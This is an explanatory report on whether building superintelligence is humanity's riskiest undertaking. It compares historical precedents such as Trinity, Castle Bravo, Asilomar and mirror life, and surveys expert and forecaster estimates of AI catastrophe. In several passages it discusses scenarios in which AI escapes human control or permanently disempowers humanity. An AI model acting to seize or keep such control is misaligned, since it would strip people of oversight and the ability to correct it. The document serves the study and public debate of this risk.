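# Is Building Superintelligence Humanity's Riskiest Undertaking? How to Judge the Gamble and the Reasons Given for It

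## What is being asked and what the terms mean

Superintelligence usually means an AI system much better than the best humans at practically all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one yet, but several companies are trying to, and some of the people who run them say that AI could end the human race. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic (which makes Claude), both signed it and continued to build AI.

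The three questions are whether humanity has ever undertaken anything riskier than building superintelligence, whether a risk of that kind could be worth taking, and whether the builders act on the reasons they give. An answer to one does not necessarily settle the others. For example, the most dangerous operation a surgeon ever performs may still be the right one, and a developer with a bad motive may have a sound argument.

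### How far AI had come by late 2026

AI systems were by then helping to build their successors. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks studying research inside Anthropic. It estimated that test scores for Anthropic's models had climbed since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the speed-up to AI, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. People still directed the work. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported from METR's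 tests of public models that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure. If the acceleration compounds, what Cotra (2026) calls a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, according to her *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Whether it will compound is an open question.

The leading developers intend to keep building more capable AI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks the industry to slow down but considers stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Das (2025) reported in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic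 risks, warns OpenAI* that Meta and Microsoft had each set up a superintelligence team by November 2025.

### The terms

The definition of superintelligence above follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote of an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter that quotes him, objects that intelligence has many dimensions. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees each have the abilities their lives require, and no single scale ranks them. This is a fair objection to calling a system simply "more intelligent". It is weaker against a definition that compares machines and humans task by task, though "much" and "practically" remain vague. The chapter also doubts that superintelligence is near enough to justify large risks, partly because of studies from 2024 and earlier that found shortcomings in AI. The pace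 of AI progress in 2026 has weakened that evidence.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks, which is a lower standard than superintelligence. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the US executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, as IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reported. In an American government document, "super intelligence" may therefore now refer to an ordinary chatbot. In the same order, Trump asked for a proposed federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

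An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. It would include a world in which machines keep people alive but never again let them decide anything important. A disaster that killed a billion people would be monstrous, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

The catastrophe probability is the chance of an existential catastrophe if superintelligence is built. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do. Her catastrophe probability is 20%, but she should put the chance that superintelligence ends in catastrophe this century at 10%. The two figures are consistent because only the first assumes that superintelligence is built. A published figure means little unless readers know which outcome and period it covers.

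The figure is a degree of belief rather than a frequency, because nobody has built many superintelligences and counted how many led to disaster. Someone who puts it at 1 in 1,000 should be as surprised by the catastrophe as by drawing the one marked ticket out of a thousand. Evidence can make such a belief better or worse founded, but ABC7 San Francisco reports no consensus on how likely any of the scenarios is.

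Expected value is the average result of a choice, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

$$EV = p_1 v_1 + p_2 v_2 + \dots + p_n v_n$$

A treatment programme with a 90% chance of saving 100 people and a 10% chance of killing 50 has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85 lives saved. The actual result will be either 100 people saved or 50 killed. The expected value is an average used to compare choices, and it doesn't show how far apart the possible outcomes are.

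The baseline is what would happen, including deaths and other dangers, if nobody built superintelligence or if somebody built it later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives the example of his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also combines two baselines when he writes that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits or places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. These need to be calculated separately, because in the first the world goes on as it is, with its diseases, while in the second somebody builds superintelligence anyway, perhaps with less care.

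### The running case

This report uses different methods to judge one invented proposal, whose numbers stay fixed. A developer has finished a superintelligent system and wants to launch it. The developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that the launch will kill everyone, and supports that figure with a safety argument, meaning the reasoning and evidence it offers to show that the launch is safe enough. If the launch goes well, the system will cure diseases and make the world much richer. The world has about 8 billion people. Once the system is running, nobody can recall it.

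The 1 in 1,000 figure is only the developer's claim. It is low enough to sound reassuring, but it is not a forecast of the real danger.

The expected toll among people alive today is 8 billion × 1/1,000 = 8 million deaths, close to the population of New York City. That figure is an average of the only two possible outcomes, in which the launch kills either nobody (999 chances in 1,000) or all 8 billion people (1 chance in 1,000).

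Whether the launch makes the world more dangerous overall depends on the baseline, which is the risk humanity would face without the system. Suppose that baseline is a 3 in 1,000 chance of extinction from war and engineered disease over the same years, and the developer puts the risk from the launch itself at 1 in 1,000. If a successful launch removes the baseline danger completely, the total risk falls to 1 in 1,000. If it removes none of it, the total rises to almost 4 in 1,000.

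### Five senses of "riskiest"

Someone who calls superintelligence humanity's riskiest undertaking may mean any of these:

- It has the highest chance of causing human extinction.
- It has the largest expected loss.
- People understand its dangers least.
- Its results are the hardest to reverse.
- It exposes most people to danger without their consent.

An undertaking can be the riskiest by one of these measures but not by another. Compare the launch in the running case with an invented war that has an even chance of killing 100 million people and no chance of killing everyone. The launch has a higher chance of causing extinction, at 1 in 1,000 against zero, but the war has more expected deaths, at 50 million against 8 million. Which has the larger expected loss depends on whether the loss from extinction includes people who would never be born, which is a moral question that no forecast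 can answer. If it does include them, and the total comes to more than 50 billion lives, the launch has the larger expected loss, because a thousandth of 50 billion is 50 million.

A risk can be poorly understood without being highly probable. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, whose designers expected a yield of 6 megatons but got 15. They had assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would do nothing, but it quickly turned into tritium, which fuelled the explosion. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes this as a case of excellent scientists missing a deadly possibility that already existed in nature. Likewise, his main fear about superintelligence is that it will uncover cheap, simple ways to cause ruin that nobody has yet thought of. An estimate can cover only the dangers its makers have listed, so poor understanding also makes the rankings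 by probability and by expected loss less reliable.

Irreversibility only partly overlaps with extinction. If a superintelligence took permanent control but kept everybody alive, there would be no extinction, yet the outcome would be as irreversible as any outcome could be. The developer in the running case can still launch after waiting a year, but cannot undo a launch. Waiting also brings an irreversible loss, since the people who die during that year cannot be brought back.

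Consent differs from the others because it concerns who bears the risk and who decides to take it, regardless of the risk's size. Someone climbing a cliff without a rope may face far worse odds than 1 in 1,000, but few people think she wrongs anyone, except perhaps her family. The developer in the running case exposes eight billion people to a risk they had no say in. Karpf (2026) presses this point against the industry in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Even granting that Amodei's concern is genuine, he asks whether AI companies should police themselves, and he notes that Amodei's own company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A law or treaty could change how superintelligence ranks on consent without changing the probability of catastrophe.

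### Roulette or surgery

Critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a healthy player risks death for a prize. Some defenders compare it, as Bostrom has, to risky surgery for a fatal illness, where a patient who refuses the operation will die anyway.

People who hold these two pictures may agree on the odds and still disagree about much else, because the pictures differ in what happens if the gamble is refused. The roulette player who puts down the gun goes home, while the patient who refuses treatment is still ill. Both pictures make the developer's choice look more defensible than it is, because the player and the patient each choose only for themselves and the developer chooses for other people too.

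Amodei thinks it is wrong to imagine AI as "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the danger depends on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He is right that the danger depends on these things, so a catastrophe probability, including the 1 in 1,000 of the running case, should be read as applying to a particular system launched in a particular way at a particular time. But launching a system is still a gamble even if developers can reduce the risk. Amodei accepts that the risk will never be precisely zero and says that the right choices can make it "very small". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that only this claim could justify Anthropic's strategy.

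### Justification and rationalisation

A claim that a company needs to be true may still be true. But the need gives outsiders a reason to ask whether the company's decision depends on the claim or whether the claim only makes the decision look better.

A justification here is a good reason that a choice depends on, so that without it the person would choose differently. A rationalisation is a reason that someone adopts because it supports a choice they already favour, and they would have made the same choice if the reason had been false. A rationalisation can still be accurate. Suppose the developer in the running case says that 1 in 1,000 is low enough to go ahead. Auditors then find an error and raise the figure to 1 in 100, and the developer says that this is low enough too. The first figure may have been an honest estimate, but the decision never depended on it.

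Nielsen means something like this when he complains that talk of balancing risks and opportunities is often a platitude before you "do whatever you were going to do anyway". Amodei claims the opposite about Anthropic, saying that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His claim has the form of a justification because it names the belief on which the company's choice depends. Whether it is a justification depends on what the company would do if it lost that belief, and outsiders need separate tests to judge that.

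### The steps of the judgement

Judging the running case, or a real proposal like it, involves the following steps. Their order matters because later steps use the results of earlier ones.

1. Compare the proposal with earlier projects that carried a possible worldwide disaster, and see how people approved them.
2. Estimate the catastrophe probability, saying which outcome and period the estimate covers.
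3. Correct the estimate for the chance that the safety argument contains an error.
4. Set the risk against the deaths that delay would allow.
5. Set it against the economic gains.
6. Choose a decision rule, a principle that turns probabilities and outcomes into a choice. Maximising expected value is one such rule. Others build in risk aversion, which means giving up some expected gain in return for less exposure to bad outcomes.
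7. Fix a tolerability limit, a stated probability of harm above which the activity may not go ahead, and settle who has the right to accept a risk below it.
8. Ask whether the developer's reasons are justifications or rationalisations.
9. Examine the race argument, the claim that a developer should build superintelligence because someone worse or less careful will otherwise do so.
10. Check what developers did when they reached a capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which they had said they would add safeguards or stop.

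## How earlier projects with a possible worldwide disaster were approved

Scientists asked whether their own work might cause a worldwide disaster long before anyone tried to build superintelligence. American physicists asked this about the atomic bomb in 1942 and went ahead. Biologists asked it about engineered bacteria in 1974, paused some experiments for several months, and then went ahead under new rules. Since 2024, another group of biologists has argued that nobody should build an organism that some of them had been working to create.

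### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists at Berkeley to work out how an atomic bomb might function. Such a bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Edward Teller, one of the group, hoped the heat of a fission bomb could also start fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. His proposed fuel was a tank of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Then he asked what the same heat would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen, since two nitrogen nuclei can also fuse. If the first fusions heated the neighbouring air enough to cause more of them, the reaction might spread around the world. The hydrogen in seawater raised a similar worry.

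Oppenheimer took the train to Michigan to tell his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton, at Compton's lakeside holiday house. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the trip to July 1943. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) puts it in the summer of 1942, which fits better because Teller had raised the question at Berkeley that summer. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

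Meanwhile Hans Bethe, who later headed the project's theory division, calculated how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to get close enough to react. He found it "incredibly unlikely", he said in a 1991 interview that Horgan printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. By Bethe's account, Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed with him.

### Why the reaction cannot spread

The reaction spreads only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. The heat strips electrons from their atoms, and most of the loss comes from the X-rays these electrons give off as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy leaves the hot region.

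Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full calculation in a classified report at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory, in August 1946. For each temperature they worked out a safety factor:

$$\text{safety factor} = \frac{\text{energy lost per second to radiation}}{\text{energy gained per second from fusion}}$$

The reaction can sustain itself only where this factor is below 1. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose assumptions that overstated the danger wherever they were unsure. For example, they assumed that nuclei with enough energy to overcome their electrical repulsion would fuse every time they collided.

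Even in a deliberately pessimistic calculation, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, and it came that low only at roughly 100 billion degrees, a temperature that no bomb came near. Bethe (1946), in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the air around an exploding bomb at about 1 million degrees, some 100,000 times cooler. A far bigger bomb would not have closed the gap either, because in a very large fireball the X-rays collide with electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy.

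Bethe checked the result against the stars. An ordinary star is about 20 million degrees at its centre, yet the carbon there would take millions of years to burn. He explained that a star stays hot because its radiation escapes very slowly, while radiation from a small heated volume of water or air escapes almost at once. He treated the stars only as supporting evidence, because physicists know their inner temperatures from theory rather than measurement.

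Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They also asked for more work, because their argument was complicated, had little experimental support and could not exclude some other form of burning. In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a new accelerator to measure the fusion rates. Wiescher and Langanke explain that nitrogen fused less readily than Teller's group had assumed, so the margin of safety was wider than the group had calculated. For security reasons nobody told the experimenters directly why the measurements mattered. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take about twenty times as much deuterium as seawater contains and a 20-million-megaton bomb.

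### What the physicists knew before the test

The first atomic explosion, the Trinity test, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, more than a year before the date on the Los Alamos report. This may be why some people think nobody did the calculation until after the test. Jason Matheny, then director of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, made this claim in a statement that CSET published.

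The evidence is against him. Bethe did his calculation in 1942, and he remembered Teller later putting Konopinski to work on a more detailed one at Los Alamos. Memories recorded decades later can be wrong, but a letter Teller sent to the physicist Enrico Fermi on 31 October 1945 supports them. Teller wrote that the risk had been greater at the first test, Trinity, because the conclusions they had then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts, which means they had reached conclusions before the test.

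In his letter, Teller also concedes that those conclusions were less secure than the later ones. He had a motive to say so, because the comparison supported his argument that a hydrogen bomb would be safe. But Wiescher and Langanke make much the same point, writing that without measured fusion rates, ignition "could not be deemed impossible".

Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. At Trinity he worried only that a part he had helped to design would fail and the bomb would fizzle. His public wording was more cautious at first. Time quoted him telling the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee, after the war, that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". He called it impossible only later. The change may reflect only a scientist's habits of speech, but it is a reason not to assume that he was as certain in 1945 as he later said.

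### The "three in a million" figure

According to a popular story, Compton let the project continue because the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below three in a million. The figure comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck wrote up for a Sunday magazine in 1959. Later writers disagree about what it meant. Nautilus describes it as a limit that Compton set in advance, while Horgan describes it as the result of a calculation and gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

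Bethe rejected the story altogether, saying that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition was impossible, so there was no probability to report. Nautilus notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which is a reason to doubt the interview itself. Compton's condition in that memoir included no number. He wrote that nobody must ever build the bombs unless the scientists could firmly conclude that they would not explode the air or the sea. The three-in-a-million figure therefore rests on one second-hand account from fourteen years after the test, which is too weak to establish the limit under which Trinity went ahead.

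Matheny's statement also mentions a 10% estimate by Fermi, which even less evidence supports. Matheny attributes it only to "one account", and Bethe said that Fermi never believed in ignition. Fermi did offer bets at Trinity on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, but as a joke to relieve the tension.

The developer in the running case would fail both versions of Compton's test. Its admitted risk of 1 in 1,000 is more than 300 times Buck's figure, and it has not concluded that the disaster cannot happen.

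Bethe was right that air either can burn in this way or cannot. But someone deciding in July 1945 did not have the measurements made in the 1950s, so they had to ask how likely it was that the physicists had made a mistake.

### Who approved Trinity

The project's own scientists and managers settled the question of ignition. They relied on an argument about energy gains and losses and, because of wartime secrecy, consulted nobody outside the project. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits them with taking the danger seriously and assigning some of their best people to it. He also points out that wanting the bomb for their country left them open to motivated thinking, and he doubts that a handful of scientists from one nation had the right to decide for everybody else. He argues that even in secret they could have asked a second team to analyse the problem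 independently and a "red team" to make the strongest case for stopping.

By Compton's account, the project would have stopped if the physicists had been unable to rule out igniting the atmosphere. But according to Wiescher and Langanke, he and Oppenheimer had also agreed in 1942 that further experiments were needed to confirm that the air was safe. The relevant measurements were made years after Trinity, so the physicists relied on their calculations when they tested the bomb. No outsider knew of the earlier condition or could hold them to it.

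Germany's armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission chain reaction might continue without end, and got no final answer. Speer wrote that Hitler disliked the idea of the earth turning into a glowing star but also joked about it. The danger does not seem to have determined Germany's choice. According to Nautilus, Germany neglected the bomb because its scientists doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war.

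Before the US Navy's atomic tests of 1946, an outsider objected. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel-winning physicist who admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, wrote to Bethe that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. His letter reached General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, but there is no clear sign that it changed the plans. Bethe publicly answered the fears about water that month and said that any improved bomb would need its own detailed check before a test.

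### Castle Bravo

In 1954, Castle Bravo, an improved hydrogen bomb, yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 (or 5, in Ord's account). It was a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

The designers had wrongly assumed that lithium-7 would not react. They relied on lithium-6, and had increased its share of the fuel, because it produces tritium when a neutron strikes it. Tritium, like deuterium, is a heavy form of hydrogen, and the two fuse easily. But the fast neutrons inside the bomb also split lithium-7 into helium and tritium, releasing another neutron each time. With this extra fuel and these extra neutrons, lithium-7 contributed more energy than lithium-6. Later American designers made it a standard ingredient.

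The US government decided to hold the test, relying on the yield Los Alamos had calculated. It did not ask the Marshall Islanders who lived downwind. Fallout reached them and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. According to Nielsen, more than a thousand people suffered serious radiation exposure, and the number of deaths is disputed. Officials could have postponed the test because of bad winds, but nobody had noticed the error about lithium.

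The error didn't endanger humanity, but it matters here because scientists from the same laboratory had spent longer on that calculation than on the one for atmospheric ignition, and knew more about fusion by then. Ord argues that people should have demanded less than a 1% chance of a major error in the ignition calculation. Since such an error did occur in a somewhat similar case, he is not sure the Manhattan Project handled the risk successfully.

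The comparison is not entirely fair to Konopinski, Marvin and Teller. They made assumptions that overstated the danger, so a moderate error would not have changed their conclusion. The designers of Castle Bravo were trying to predict the yield accurately, so they could err in either direction. But pessimistic assumptions protect only against errors in the processes a calculation includes. The designers of Castle Bravo left out a process, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller admitted in their 1946 report that they might have done so too.

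### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Other scientists feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes from person to person, and Berg postponed the experiment.

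In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments until somebody had assessed the hazards. They had no legal power to enforce this, but researchers appear to have complied. The following February about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what to do next. Most were molecular biologists, although the organisers also invited lawyers and journalists.

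Nobody at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA could give a credible probability of disaster. The scientists instead matched safeguards to how dangerous each type of experiment seemed. Riskier work required more tightly sealed laboratories and bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside. They postponed a few experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded. It later relaxed the rules as research continued without the feared epidemics.

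So the scientists decided first and a public agency followed. Researchers who kept to the rules would not have run an experiment without adequate containment. But most of those at Asilomar wanted the research to continue, which weakens their verdict, and the wider public had almost no part in the decision. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted the riskier experiments at local universities while a panel of ordinary residents examined the question. The panel let the work go ahead with additional safeguards.

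The biologists could start with weakened organisms in sealed rooms, learn from the results, and adjust the rules before doing anything more dangerous. The physicists at Trinity could not work in stages like this, because no smaller test could settle whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things have a handedness, as gloves do. The amino acids that make up proteins are almost all left-handed, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Researchers wanted to make one for scientific reasons, and mirror molecules also have possible medical uses because the body breaks them down slowly.

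In December 2024, thirty-eight scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. They published a technical report of about 300 pages alongside the article. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave up the goal after studying the risks.

The group argued that immune systems recognise and destroy microbes partly through molecules whose shapes fit together, and that many of these would not fit a mirror bacterium. Viruses that infect bacteria would probably fail to infect it, and many of its other natural enemies might struggle to digest it. If it could live on nutrients that have no handedness, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The group gave no probability for this. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the group thought the ability to do so was probably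 at least a decade away.

No single body has decided for the whole world. The group brought together people who build synthetic cells and specialists in immunity, ecology and plant disease, and published its case so that others could criticise it. It proposed that the work stay off limits unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Under that rule, not knowing how dangerous mirror life would be is enough reason to stop the project, whereas the Castle Bravo test went ahead because nobody knew of a problem.

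The group's restraint is evidence that scientists can give up their own project. But they gave up less than an AI company would by stopping, because nobody had a working product, no large business depended on making one, and researchers could keep most of the expected medical benefits by continuing to study mirror molecules. The appeal also does not bind laboratories that disagree with it.

### The cases side by side

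None of these decisions was based on a trustworthy probability of worldwide disaster. The Manhattan Project's physicists went ahead because they believed they had ruled the disaster out. The people building superintelligence don't claim to have done so, and Amodei says the risk from it will never be precisely zero. In that respect, their position is weaker than the physicists' was in 1945, whatever the correct probability is.

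We can infer little from our survival about how careful the physicists were, because nobody would be here to study a test that had ignited the air. The main danger of the atomic bomb was its use in war. Bethe wrote in 1946 that atomic war was an immeasurably greater danger than ignition, and Ord considers it a live possibility that smoke from burning cities could cool the earth enough to cause human extinction. The table covers only the danger from the Trinity test, not from the arsenals that followed.

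| Undertaking | Chance of human extinction | Expected loss | Understanding of the danger | Reversibility | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity test | None, as later work showed; the physicists thought it extremely unlikely at most | None from ignition, as later work showed | Good theory, but no measured fusion rates | Ignition would have been irreversible | Nobody outside the project had a say |
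| Castle Bravo | No known way for the test to cause it | Radiation injuries and a disputed number of deaths | The designers overlooked a reaction that more than doubled the yield | Long-lasting contamination of some islands | The islanders downwind had no say |
| Recombinant DNA | No credible estimate in 1975 | A feared epidemic that did not occur | Poor in 1975, much better after years of contained work | Experiments could stop, but an escaped organism might have spread | Scientists decided first; public bodies joined later |
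| Mirror bacteria | No agreed estimate | Possibly very large, and not limited to humans | Detailed arguments, but no mirror bacterium to study | Probably irreversible after a release | Those exposed could not all consent; the scientists propose not creating any |
| Superintelligence | Disputed | Disputed; depends partly on whether people never born count | No accepted theory that rules the disaster out | Loss of human control could be permanent | Mostly companies decide; few of those exposed have a say |

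## Estimating the chance that superintelligence ends in catastrophe

The physicists who worried about igniting the air could work out how much energy a hot region would gain and how much it would lose. Nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence, so every published figure starts from somebody's judgement. Some researchers survey AI scientists. Others run panels of people with good forecasting records, or split the disaster into steps and multiply the probabilities of each step. Journalists mostly ask famous people for their estimates. The estimates range from less than 1 in 10,000 to near certainty.

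Part of that spread comes from people answering different questions. In an MIT study published in June 2026, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Covid-19 easily met that definition but was nowhere near an existential catastrophe.

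### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

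The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The question had no deadline and was not conditional on anyone building superintelligence, so the answers don't estimate the chance of catastrophe if someone does.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the same question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in the 2023 survey. The means are higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of respondents to the newer survey answered 1% or less and another quarter 25% or more, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That is a little too strong, because about three-quarters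 of these researchers gave a figure at least ten times higher than the 1 in 1,000 estimated by the developer in the running case.

The researchers may not be good judges of this risk. They know how to train AI systems, but the risk also depends on what companies and governments do, and nobody has observed a superintelligence. Their answers also change with the wording of the question. In the newer survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, they gave a 50% chance by 2098, even though machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

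The catastrophe questions had a similar problem in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on that survey, reports a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment from any AI advance, but 10% when the question specified that humans had been unable to control the AI. The second event is a case of the first, so it cannot be more probable. Different people answered the two versions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that a vivid description can double the median.

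AI Impacts thinks its sample also probably included too few people at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Who is asked can greatly affect the results. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% range. People who go to such an event are not typical, and the organisers had also changed the wording slightly.

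Repeating a figure doesn't make it more reliable either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The typical answer was about 10%, probably because the models' training data included the published polls. Headlines about the 2023 survey, which Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes, also repeated a figure, announcing that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. They left out that the question also covered disempowerment and that the researchers disagreed.

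### Panels of forecasters

Superforecasters are people who have predicted checkable events, such as elections and wars, more accurately than most others. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament in which 89 of them debated long-term dangers with subject experts. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was about 3%. Debate hardly narrowed the gap. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. Those who best predicted the other participants' answers gave lower estimates of risk, but their skill at this may reflect good judgement or only familiarity with the majority view.

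The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller follow-up, in which 22 people from the two camps looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The worried camp put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. One of the best test questions they found would close only about 1 percentage point of that gap. Much of their disagreement was about how soon things would go wrong, because their estimates for the next thousand years were closer. Over that period, the worried camp put the chance of AI severely harming humanity at 40%, and the sceptics at 30%. Severe harm could mean extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery.

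Newer figures come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys a few hundred AI experts along with superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios:

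| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid scenario comes close to assuming superintelligence, so 10% by 2100 is the panel's closest estimate of the chance that superintelligence ends in catastrophe. But that estimate is for a different outcome, which includes disasters from which humanity could recover and excludes a permanent loss of control that kills no one.

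Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within months or a few years. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked that way. In *The problem with P(doom)* ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), Harford (2026) notes that waiting for a deadline is not a satisfactory test of a prediction that everybody will die. One way around this is to ask about smaller disasters. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. If such events come much earlier or later than expected, we will learn something about who understands the technology, though perhaps not much about extinction.

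Harford also describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock that uses AI systems to make forecasts. Their estimates of the chance that AI kills around a billion people are less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. These figures are compatible with the human panel's but only weakly confirm them, because AI systems can draw on published human forecasts.

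### What named people have said

Individual estimates attract the most attention and are the easiest to misreport. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, then wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade", meaning by about 2036. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes both men accurately, but its summary says more than 10% "this decade". The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) attributes the same forecast to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic. Both articles combine Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline, which produces a forecast that neither man made and that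 ends about six years earlier than Hubinger's.

In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared that year's Nobel Prize in Physics for early work on neural networks, put the chance of AI killing all humans within thirty years at 10% to 20%. He later told the BBC that a 10% chance of this happening within a decade did not seem unreasonable. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

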